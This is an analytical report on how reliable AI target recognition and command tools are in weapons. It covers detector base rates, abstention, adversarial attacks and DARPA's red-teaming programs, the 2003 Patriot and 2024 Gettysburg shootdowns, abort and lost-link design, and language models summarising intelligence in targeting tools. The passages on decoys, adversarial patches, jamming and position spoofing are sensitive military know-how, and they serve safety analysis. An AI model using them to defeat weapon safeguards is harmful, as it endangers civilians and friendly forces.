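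Engineers therefore want to estimate a deployed model's accuracy from its output alone. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) shows that one common family of such methods tends to overestimate a radar detector's performance after a shift. The paper proposes comparing the mix of answers the detector now gives with the mix of labels in its training data. If 1 percent of the training samples contained a target and the detector now reports targets in 10 percent, something has probably changed. In a war, though, there may be more targets because enemy forces have arrived, and the comparison alone would not distinguish that from a failing detector.

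### When real targets are rare

Most of a detector's alerts can be false even when the detector is accurate and stable. Suppose a drone surveys 10,000 objects, of which 20 are real targets. Its detector finds 95 percent of the real targets (its sensitivity) and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the other objects.

The detector finds 0.95 × 20 = 19 targets and raises 0.01 × 9,980 ≈ 100 false alarms. Roughly one in six of its alerts is therefore correct (19 of about 119).

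In general, if s is the sensitivity, f the false alarm rate and π the share of objects that are real targets (the base rate), then

share of alerts that are right = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π)).

The next table changes one or two of these numbers at a time.

| Conditions | Targets found | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 19 | 100 | 16% |
| Sensitivity of 99% | 20 | 100 | 17% |
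| False alarm rate of 0.1% | 19 | 10 | 66% |
| 2,000 real targets among the 10,000 objects | 1,900 | 80 | 96% |
| Sensitivity of 60% and false alarm rate of 5%, as might happen in snow | 12 | 499 | 2% |

Cutting false alarms makes an alert much more likely to be right, while finding more of the targets barely helps. If a munition may attack only when an alert is at least 99 percent likely to be right, and there are 20 targets among 10,000 objects, its detector could raise a false alarm on only about one in 52,000 harmless objects.

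The base rate also affects calibration. If half the objects in the developers' test set were targets, 99 percent of the same detector's alerts would be right, and a calibrated score for an alert would be 99 percent. In the survey, an alert with that score would be right only 16 percent of the time, even though the objects looked just as they did in the test set. Engineers can correct for this change in the base rate, called label shift, if they know the new rate, but the survey is usually done to find out how many targets are present.

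A second sensor helps if its errors are independent of the first's. If it has the same error rates and both sensors must agree, about 18 targets and one false alarm remain, so 95 percent of alerts are correct. If a tenth of the first sensor's false alarms have a cause that also triggers a false alarm in the second, such as a misleading background, about 11 false alarms remain and only 62 percent of alerts are correct.

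US planners might accept weaker recognition at sea partly because of the base rate of hostile targets there. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the reporter Katrina Manson relays an argument from people in the field that, once civilian ships have had time to leave a section of ocean, everything still in it is essentially hostile. An algorithm that can tell only that something is there might then be good enough. The argument depends on the civilians having left and on friendly ships staying out. It fails in a city, where almost everything in view is civilian.

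### Abstention

A classifier can abstain, giving no answer, when its confidence is too low. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and, if answers with higher confidence scores are more likely to be correct, also lowers the error rate among the answers.

Suppose a calibrated network examines 1,000 vehicles. It will mislabel about 6 of the 600 it labels with 99 percent confidence, 30 of the 300 at 90 percent and 40 of the 100 at 60 percent.

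| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Wrong labels | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 76 | 7.6% |
| 90% | 90% | 36 | 4% |
| 99% | 60% | 6 | 1% |

The strictest setting removes 70 of the 76 errors but leaves 400 vehicles without a label. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to those 400. A loitering munition can look again from another side, but for a missile defense battery, "no answer" may amount to a decision to hold fire. If the unanswered cases go to an operator, the operator needs time to review them. An enemy who cannot fool the classifier may also try to blur its view until it abstains every time.

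*An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) measured how often a system abstained from classifying vehicles in civilian traffic. Moving to unfamiliar data raised the abstention rate from 2.4 to 25.0 percent for minivans, but only from 5.5 to 7.1 percent for passenger cars. The paper interprets the minivan result as the mechanism working properly, since the system abstained where it might otherwise have given a wrong label without warning.

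Abstaining below a confidence threshold works only if the network's confidence falls when its accuracy does. Suppose the munition in the table flies to a town with 50 buses of a type missing from the network's training images, and the network labels each one a military truck with 99 percent confidence, so all 50 pass the strictest threshold. The error rate among answers rises from 1 percent to 8.6 percent, higher than when the network answered everything. In the Air Force test, if every score had been close to 90 percent, a threshold of 80 percent would have removed no errors.

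Abstention fails here because the same network produces the label and the confidence score, so one flaw corrupts both. A partial remedy is to base the decision to abstain on other information. A drone can calculate its viewing angle from its altitude and camera position, and get the terrain type from a map. A simple rule could block any label when those values fall outside the conditions in which testers measured the network. Engineers can verify such a rule like any other run-time monitor. It would have detected the change of angle in the Air Force test, but it would not detect a new type of bus on a familiar road.

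### Measurements from the field

The few public figures on target recognition in real operations are mostly old and come largely from Project Maven, which the DoD started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Maven now feeds a command system where people check the labels. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reported that a week after combat trials began, the algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy.

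Later figures for Maven were lower. Nordot, citing Bloomberg, reports that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and 30 percent in snow. The lower figures don't show that Maven got worse, because the objects and images were different. They also don't include the false alarm rate, which is needed to work out how many of Maven's alerts were right.

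The snow figure fits Manson's account of early 2022, when US forces began to use Maven in support of Ukraine. The models had not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The team gathered new satellite images, including some of the column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, and had companies retrain the algorithms on them overnight, after which the models started to find things. Retraining can therefore adapt a model to new conditions quickly when the new objects are plentiful, in the open and already known to be hostile, none of which is true of a single bus on a side street.

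The American record on drones is weaker. In March 2026 Manson said that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the autonomous drones the US is developing. Developers had trained the models on large amounts of data on Chinese ships, and in a 2025 demonstration the models could sometimes recognize a Chinese destroyer. Manson attributes much of the trouble to late deliveries, infighting and the difficulty of fitting the software to many kinds of drone, so better accuracy alone would not have solved it.

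SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026) is more optimistic about the technology, arguing that computer vision is mature and that US agencies have been too slow to use it. But the two functions it calls proven are detecting changes from a known baseline over wide areas and monitoring objects over time. Both produce leads for analysts, who can discard a false alarm with little harm. A munition in its final dive leaves no such room for error, so SCSP and Manson may both be right.

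Ukraine has far more experience with target recognition on board small drones. The CSIS study, published in March 2025 and based on dozens of interviews, found that the range at which drones could recognize a target had grown from 300 meters to an average of 1 km in combat, and to 2 km in ideal conditions. It also reports that fog, rain, snow and darkness still weakened the sensors, that software and operators both had trouble in dense towns, and that both armies used decoys.

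The most impressive figure in the study is a rise in successful strikes from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent with autonomous navigation. It measures whether the drone reached its target after jamming cut the pilot's signal, not whether the software labeled the target correctly. A drone that locked onto a burned-out tank and hit it could count as a success. The size of the gain also depends on the starting point. According to The Christian Science Monitor, a Ukrainian official put most units' hit rate at 30 to 50 percent in 2024, and as low as 10 percent only for new pilots. For most units, a rate of 80 percent would therefore be roughly a doubling.

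AI guidance was still rare on Ukrainian drones in 2024. Of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine put on contract that year, only about 10,000 definitely used it (Breaking Defense, 2025). Its use has spread quickly since. Trench Art, a blog on the war, dates large-scale use to 2025 on short-range drones and to 2026 on mid-range, fixed-wing drones. In June 2026 the New York Times counted dozens of AI-assisted strikes by interceptor drones on Russia's Shahed-type attack drones since November (reposted by JL, 2026).

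A Shahed drone is comparatively easy to recognize. Few civilian objects of its size and speed fly over wartime Ukraine, so the background is plain and an object that fits the description is likely to be a Shahed. Ground targets are harder, but software is increasingly used to identify them too. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) cites Ukraine's defense ministry as saying that long-range drones analyze live video in the last phase of flight to identify military equipment. No public measurement from 2025 or 2026 appears to show how often those identifications are correct.

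### Decoys and designed deception

The errors described so far can happen without enemy action, but in war an enemy also tries to cause them. Decoys and camouflage are the oldest methods, and they work on people as well as on software. The CSIS study reports that decoys confuse recognition algorithms in Ukraine, but also that AI can detect subtle differences that human observers miss. Both can be true at different times, since each side adapts. The study concludes that the models need constant updates with real battlefield data to stay accurate.

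Combining sensors that measure different physical properties can make decoys less effective, because a decoy with the shape of a real vehicle may also need to match its heat. Skydio, an American company whose reconnaissance drones fly in Ukraine, includes a thermal camera that can help an operator judge whether a vehicle has run recently or been abandoned.

Adversarial attacks are a newer problem, in which an attacker changes the input, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice, to make a learned model give a wrong answer. In an example DARPA gave in 2019, visual alterations to a stop sign led a self-driving car's software to read it as a 45 mph speed limit, while a person would still have seen a stop sign. In a weapon, such a change could make the model miss a target or mistake a harmless object for one, and the confidence score would give no warning.

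DARPA created its program Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) to develop defenses. Those that existed tended to work only against the particular attack their designers had in mind, and GARD aimed for defenses that would hold against broad categories. DARPA's *GARD* lists what its researchers, at IBM, MITRE, Two Six Technologies, the University of Chicago and Google, have released to the public:

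- Armory, a testbed that runs repeatable trials of a defense against known attacks
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for attacking and defending models, which began outside the program
- APRICOT, a dataset for studying how well printed patches deceive object detectors in the real world
- self-study material from Google with sample defenses that learners can try to break

These tools are useful because a developer who tests a defense only against weak attacks will overrate it. However, they are for testing and teaching, and none is a defense that works against broad categories of attack. When the tools came out, GARD's manager, Bruce Draper, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that ways to protect already-trained models were "brand new" (*DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*).

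### Do laboratory attacks work in the field?

Most demonstrations of adversarial attacks come from laboratories. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) points out that researchers there control the data and can see inside the model. An enemy usually can do neither. A pattern that works on a clean image at a fixed distance may also fail in dust and changing light, or when a drone sees it from above for two seconds, so on this view laboratory results exaggerate the danger.

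Studies that attack only the recognition model could also understate the danger. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Nathaniel Bastian, an Army officer who manages DARPA's current program on the subject, said that researchers have concentrated too much on the model. An enemy could also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the training data, and could combine several of these attacks with ordinary jamming. In Ukraine, decoys already confuse recognition software, and using them requires no access to its inner workings.

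Published evidence is not enough to settle how vulnerable battlefield AI is to adversarial attacks. DARPA's *SABER* states that such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the operational risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown." Because these statements reflect a lack of testing, they are not evidence that the systems are safe.

The program, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to supply those tests. It is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy to find weaknesses before a real enemy does. Bastian (2025), in a paper of the same name, hypothesizes that a team with the latest physical, cyber, electronic warfare and adversarial AI techniques can assess battlefield systems better than a team without them.

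The plan has two nine-month exercises. In the first, a crewless ground vehicle drives across increasingly difficult terrain while the red team tries to degrade its perception, and the main measure is its average speed. In the second, a small rotary-wing drone flies reconnaissance and strike missions, and the measure is how many it completes. Each exercise includes four experiments, and DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) says each experiment will last at least seven days.

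The program scores the red team's effectiveness as

R = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C).

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack on a common scale, and the θ weights add up to 1. If an attack slows the vehicle from 20 km/h to 10 km/h, P is 0.5, and if T and C are also 0.5, R is 2. With equal weights, a better attack that slows the vehicle to 5 km/h for the same time and cost raises R to 2.4. This 20 percent improvement is the target for the third experiment, and the target for the fourth is 40 percent.

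A rising R would show that the red team is getting better, but not whether the vehicle is safe enough to use. Bastian's slides also call 1/R a proxy for operational security risk, which is hard to reconcile with the formula, because 1/R falls as the attacks become more damaging. Neither main measure counts wrong target labels. A vehicle that slows down under attack fails fairly safely, unlike a drone that completes its strike on the wrong truck. Evaluators could find such errors in the strike missions if they record what each drone hit as well as whether it finished.

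DARPA's first known SABER awards are both dated February 1, 2026. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists one of $3,888,370 to BAE Systems, and GovContractFinder's listing of the same title (2026) gives another of $4,699,075. In May the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attack techniques and take part in field tests. This may be the second of those awards.

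DARPA does not appear to have published any results. The 24-month plan begins with four months of preparation, so if it started with the February awards, the ground vehicle exercise will run until early 2027 and the drone exercise will follow.

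## Human supervision, abort commands and lost contact

When target recognition software mislabels an object, the last safeguard is often a person who can stop the attack. Safety engineers can treat that person as a component with a failure rate that depends on equipment, training and the time available.

### What a veto requires

For a veto to work, the operator has to notice a problem, understand it and decide to intervene, and the command has to reach the weapon in time. The chance of success is

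P(veto works) = P(notice) × P(understand) × P(decide) × P(command arrives in time),

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. If the values are 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.95, the operator stops only 73 percent of wrongful attacks. A perfect radio link would raise that to just 77 percent.

If the operator faints, looks away or loses the link, a weapon that needs approval to fire holds fire, while one that fires unless vetoed attacks. Requiring approval is therefore the fail-safe choice wherever holding fire is safe, which isn't always the case in missile defense.

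### How much time is left for judgment

Suppose a missile defense battery detects a missile 20 km away, flying at 680 m/s, about twice the speed of sound. It will arrive in 20,000 / 680 ≈ 29 seconds, but the crew cannot spend all of that time thinking. Say the radar needs 4 seconds to establish a track, the computer 2 seconds to classify and display it, and the launcher 1 second to fire. If the interceptor has to meet the missile at least 5 km away and averages 1,000 m/s, it needs another 5 seconds. The missile reaches the 5 km point after 22 seconds, so the crew has

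22 − 4 − 2 − 1 − 5 = 10 seconds.

| Conditions | Missile reaches 5 km after | Left for judgment |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 22 s | 10 s |
| Detection at 40 km | 51 s | 39 s |
| Detection at 10 km | 7 s | None |
| Missile flies at 1,360 m/s | 11 s | None |
| Data from headquarters arrive 5 s late | 22 s | 5 s |

An operator with ten seconds can press a button, but probably can't ask another unit whether it has aircraft in the area. If there is no time to intervene, people can exercise judgment only beforehand, by deciding where, when and against what the battery may fire automatically.

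### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air and missile defense system fires only if an operator authorizes the engagement in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on such systems for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost nothing else would be flying. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, and its automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence an engagement.

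During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The first was a British Tornado, which was descending toward its base in Kuwait in the early hours of March 23. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how several safeguards failed together:

- Patriot's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Its criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was thought to have, and the Tornado's descent matched them.
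- The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The Tornado didn't reply, probably because of a power failure that its cockpit did not show.
- The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted IFF mode, but its crew had not loaded the codes.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery.

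The last two failures may have shared a cause, because the inquiry thought that poor communications might have made the codes harder to get. The inquiry also lists "autonomous" operation as a factor, by which it means that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. The crew, not the computer, launched the missile, in line with their rules for self-defense.

The British inquiry says the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, puts it at less than 10 seconds. The two figures may be measured from different starting points. According to the inquiry, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited, because the jet's flight path was changing. But waiting would have been dangerous if the track had been a real missile, and the Army had trained crews to engage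 early and trust the system.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Later in the campaign, radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, an officer at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, but the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor destroyed the aircraft and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

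Keeping the launchers on standby had worked as an interlock, but taking them off standby was the last step before firing. Switching the batteries to semi-automatic mode would have been safer, because a ready launcher would still have needed a separate command to fire.

### What the reviews concluded

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles did any damage. The board blamed the shootdowns of friendly aircraft on poor identification friend or foe (IFF), weak data sharing between air defense systems, and a largely automatic way of operating. Operating that way suited heavy missile attacks, but those nine missiles were mixed in with about 41,000 coalition flights over 30 days. The board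 recommended giving operators more control.

Two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. There were 41,000 flights, so about 1 in 20,000 was hit. The 18 percent figure is the better guide to how far a crew should have trusted a decision to fire, while the rate per flight is the better guide to the risk a pilot took on each flight.

The Army's inquiry criticized training that stressed "rote drills" over judgment. Hawley quotes its conclusion that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard." According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, so their skill at keeping track of aircraft had "atrophied."

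The Army also had warnings. Philip Coyle, who oversaw Pentagon weapons tests from 1994 to 2001, told CBS News that Patriot crews in those tests would have shot down friendly planes if they had used real missiles. An Army investigator later said that a 1992 paper by Hawley on the dangers of automating air defense had "predicted everything."

Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* says that automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the Tornado's loss. The British findings make that doubtful, because a working IFF reply would have prevented the misclassification.

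After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. This made another wrongful launch unlikely, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask for permission. In Hawley's view, the order effectively removed Patriot from combat.

The Army later added oversight and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. It tested new software and a new command post in 2006, but Hawley reports that friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent." Army evaluators concluded that the new software demanded more skill than the standard training provided. By 2017 Hawley argued that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever mode it is set to.

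### How the Navy runs Aegis

The Navy's Aegis system defends ships with radars, missiles and modes similar to Patriot's. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's research center CSET, compares the two systems. In 2002 the Army told Patriot crews to fight in automatic mode by default. The Navy has several qualified sailors identify each radar track, which they can do by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy manual warns that identification friend or foe (IFF) may be faulty and advises crews to send as many aircraft as possible to look at an unidentified contact. But it also says that if time is short and no correct reply comes, crews must assume the contact is an enemy.

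Relying more on people did not prevent errors. In 1988, while fighting Iranian boats, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. CSET reports that Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, while the crew reported a military aircraft descending. In *Machine Failing* (2024), which uses the Vincennes as one of four cases, Ding puts more of the blame on how the military buys and develops software.

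In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The two aviators ejected safely. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18. The crew had mistaken both jets for anti-ship missiles from Yemen's Houthi forces. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the sailors on watch didn't know that the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was not working, a fault the Navy later found on other ships. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its carrier group. The Navy has since spent over $55 million fixing Aegis.

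The Gettysburg's captain, like the Tornado's crew, had an identification system that failed without a warning. People can be an independent check on a computer only if they know when its inputs are missing. A screen that showed "IFF not working" instead of "no reply" would have given the captain a reason to doubt the threat.

Such accidents continue. Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, and on December 4 an American aircraft brought down a US F-16 (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). The F-16 investigation is still open, so it is too early to say whether automation played a part.

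### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Researchers cannot tell from accidents how common either error is, because investigators rarely study cases where nothing went wrong.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured both in an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The experiment compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all 25 or younger and university educated. Each participant had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. A human analyst or an AI then offered an opinion, which was wrong about half the time, and the participant could switch answers.

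| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched answers, according to the text | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Switched answers, according to the summary tables | 14% | 23% |
| Correct in the practice round | 77% | 52% |

The paper reports two sets of switching rates and does not reconcile them, but in both, the cadets switched a little over half as often as the public. In the easier trials with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer 9 percent of the time. About half of that advice was wrong, so wrong advice changed their answers in roughly 18 percent of cases.

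The experiment shows that the cadets and the public behaved differently, but not that training was the cause. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI made the cadets more careful. A simpler explanation is that the cadets had less need of advice. The public scored 52 percent in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers, so they had good reason to take it. The public also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets.

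Cadets switched 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6 percent when testing was described as still under way. Whether the adviser was human or AI made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. It also means that a label on a screen can nearly double how often people defer, even when, as in this experiment, the label has no connection to accuracy.

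Other studies that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation bias errors with a system that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Improving the software may therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to catch. The studies also found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, and that the most effective interfaces make users question the output and check it independently. For a weapon, this could mean having the operator identify the object before the computer's label appears, if there is time.

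Training has to include cases where the computer is wrong. Hawley recommends "tough cases" that teach operators when to trust the system. But rare failures are hard to simulate, and the Army moves Patriot crews to other jobs before they become truly proficient.

### Abort commands in flight, at sea and on the ground

An operator can stop an attack only if the abort command still works when the operator decides to use it. Suppose a loitering munition is diving at a truck at 60 m/s when a bus pulls up. The operator takes 2 seconds to react, and the command takes 1 second to arrive. If the munition can accelerate sideways at 10 m/s², it needs √(2 × 60 / 10) ≈ 3.5 seconds to shift its point of impact by 60 m. The abort therefore achieves that shift only if the bus appears at least 6.5 seconds before impact, when the munition is about 390 m away.

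If an abort command also disarms the warhead at once, it is still useful even if the bus appears as late as 3 seconds, or 180 m, before impact. The airframe would still hit, but without an explosion. Designers should therefore have an abort disarm the munition first and then steer it away.

An abort function helps only if someone realizes in time that they need it. Patriot operators can abort an interceptor in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer in the F/A-18 case for not doing so. Hawley thinks this was unfair, since the crew probably never knew they had fired at an aircraft. In the Gettysburg case, a pilot radioed "Stop shooting at us," but a watch officer gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

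A crewless boat with its engine cut would drift almost 22 km in six hours in a current of 1 m/s, perhaps into a shipping lane. Its safe state should include a disarmed weapon, a way to hold position and a warning light or beacon. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so an underwater vehicle needs either sound signals, which take 10 seconds to travel 15 km, or a timer that brings it to the surface.

A ground vehicle can usually stop, using brakes that engage when power fails, as on a train. Its gun needs a separate abort command, because the vehicle can still shoot after it stops.

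Designers also have to decide who may give these orders. Under the Department of Defense's 2021 guide to crewless systems, a human commander may authorize a person or software to control a vehicle, and may withdraw or transfer that authority. During a handover, two stations may appear to be in charge. A sensible rule would let either station abort an attack but allow only the one with current authority to resume it.

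### What to do when contact is lost

A weapon that loses its radio link cannot receive an abort command, so its designers must choose its response in advance. The main options are:

| Response | Safest when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Navigation works and the route is clear | False position signals lead it astray, or an enemy follows it to its base |
| Loiter or hold position | The interruption is probably short | It uses up the fuel it needs for other options |
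| Land or stop | The ground is empty and in friendly hands | An enemy captures it, or civilians find a live warhead |
| Self-neutralize | It cannot return and nobody is nearby | The mechanism fails, or fragments hit someone |
| Continue the mission | It is seconds from a target that an operator chose, or stopping would endanger people | The scene has changed since the operator last saw it |

For a reconnaissance drone, a good sequence is to loiter briefly, try to regain the signal, and then return. A loitering munition that is still searching for a target should disarm and go to an empty area. A missile defense battery that loses contact with its headquarters may need to keep defending itself, though the Tornado case is a reason to give it stricter firing rules while it is out of contact.

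Continuing an attack becomes more dangerous the longer a munition has been out of contact. Suppose the chance that civilians arrive beside the target is 1 percent in every ten seconds. If the munition loses contact 20 seconds before impact, the risk is about 2 percent. After 20 minutes without contact, it is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 70 percent. An expiry time on the operator's approval accounts for this difference, which a fixed rule to continue or to abort would ignore.

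The weapon also needs a rule for when to treat the link as lost. Suppose it is due to receive a signal every second, and one in ten fails to arrive, at random. If it treats the link as lost after three misses in a row, it will be wrong about three times an hour. Waiting for five misses cuts this to about once in 31 hours, but at 60 m/s the munition flies another 120 m before it reacts.

An enemy can cause the loss of contact on purpose by jamming the link. If drones fly home when they lose it, a jammer protects whatever is near it, and the enemy doesn't have to shoot any drones down. If they land, the enemy can collect them, and if they destroy themselves, the enemy gets rid of them without using ammunition. Jamming combined with false position signals can be worse, because a drone trying to return home may fly to a place the enemy has chosen.

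A response that is fail-safe against accidents can therefore still be a weakness in combat. Designers can reduce this weakness by varying the route home, using navigation that works without satellites, and having the drone leave the jammed area before it tries anything else. They should also authenticate abort commands, since an enemy who could forge one could stop a whole fleet. But a damaged or outdated key could then block a genuine abort.

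### Does jamming make autonomy necessary?

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that drones that need a human operator are useless where the enemy jams their link. CSIS reported a sharp rise in successful strikes in Ukraine, which supports this argument. A country that insisted on a constant link might lose more soldiers or resort to artillery, whose shells can't be recalled either.

However, that rise came from autonomous navigation, a narrower kind of autonomy in which an operator can still choose the target beforehand. It doesn't show that the drone should choose a new target if the first has gone. Some drones also trail a fiber-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, though the cable limits their range and can snag.

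Jamming also tends to make independent target selection less safe. An enemy who jams the link may also falsify position signals and place decoys, so the software would be choosing targets when its data are least trustworthy and nobody can correct it.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service, and calls for certification before the DoD awards a contract. This makes particular sense for lost-link behavior, which an operator cannot change after the link is lost.

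### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that some systems will have serious accidents however careful people are. Such systems are tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. They are also complex, so their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw. Ten parts can interact in 45 pairs, and a hundred parts in 4,950. Extra safeguards add more parts, so they may create new ways to fail.

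Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on its autonomy policy, has applied this argument to autonomous weapons. Enemies look for unexpected interactions, testers cannot try them all, and a fleet running the same software can make the same mistake everywhere at once. The harm then depends partly on how many attacks the weapons carry out before people regain control.

The F/A-18 shootdown fits the theory well. Radar interference, a standby rule, an automatic mode and a missile with its own seeker combined in a way no one had planned for, and the standby rule was a safety measure. The number of opportunities for error also matters. If Patriot units observed friendly aircraft two million times, with a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly firing each time, the chance of at least one shootdown would be 86 percent.

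Researchers on high-reliability organizations reply that some groups run dangerous, complex systems for years with very few accidents. Hawley cites the work of Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, whose examples include air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks. People in these organizations constantly look for small errors and do not assume that a quiet period means the system is safe. Hawley thinks Patriot units did not meet this standard in 2003 and still did not in 2017.

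High reliability is difficult to maintain, even on aircraft carriers. During the deployment in which the Gettysburg shot down the F/A-18, the carrier Harry S. Truman collided with a merchant ship and later lost a jet when an arresting wire failed. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists poor maintenance, low staffing and insufficient training among the factors in the wire's failure. An armed force cannot count on wartime crews to make up for flaws in a weapon's design, although these accidents don't refute the high-reliability argument.

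Ding argues that both theories overlook how the military acquires software. In 2017, the destroyer USS John McCain hit a tanker and ten sailors died. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software. The Navy's review criticized designers for adding automation without considering its effect on trained operators.

These explanations are compatible. Good crews can make accidents rarer, and designers can loosen the coupling so that a crew has time to catch an error. In the F/A-18 case, a separate command to fire might have added a few seconds. A crew with ten seconds to decide could accept that delay, but it would be too long if the missile were twice as fast.

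## AI models in command and targeting tools

A missile defense crew may have ten seconds to judge one radar track. The staff who plan strikes on buildings and bases traditionally had hours or days, enough time to request a new photograph or ask a colleague. Command tools, which propose targets and draft plans, have cut much of that work to minutes. Their output can also look finished to the commander even when it contains a mistake.

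### From sensor feeds to a list of targets

The best-known command tool is the Maven Smart System, which the American data company Palantir builds for the DoD. It grew out of Project Maven's work on drone video. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Katrina Manson compares it to "Google Earth for war," a map with white dots that each include details such as what is there and whether it is friendly or hostile.

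Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It also identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and drafts a plan, including the direction of attack and the munition. Air Force Times reports that Anthropic's Claude, a language model inside Maven, ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike.

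A tool of this kind works in roughly the following steps. The errors are hypothetical.

| Step | What the tool does | How an error can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Takes in images, signals and database records | A record is years out of date |
| Locate | Ties each report to a point on the map | A coordinate changes slightly during copying |
| Identify | Labels what is at that point | Image recognition mistakes a bus for a truck |
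| Summarize | Condenses many reports into a few lines | The language model invents a fact or leaves out a doubt |
| Rank | Puts the most valuable targets first | The ranking reflects value but not uncertainty |
| Plan | Matches each target with a unit and a munition | The plan treats every earlier error as settled |
| Approve | Shows the result to a person, who decides | The person sees only the summary |

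A small error by a language model in copying coordinates can move a point to a different building. Changing the third decimal place of a latitude by one, for example, moves the point 111 meters. Designers can prevent this by having ordinary software copy coordinates from the original record, so that the model never writes them.

A summary can mislead even when it contains nothing false. For example, a model might shorten a report that reads "Probably a barracks in 2016, no recent images" to "Barracks," leaving out the uncertainty and the age of the information, the two details a commander most needs.

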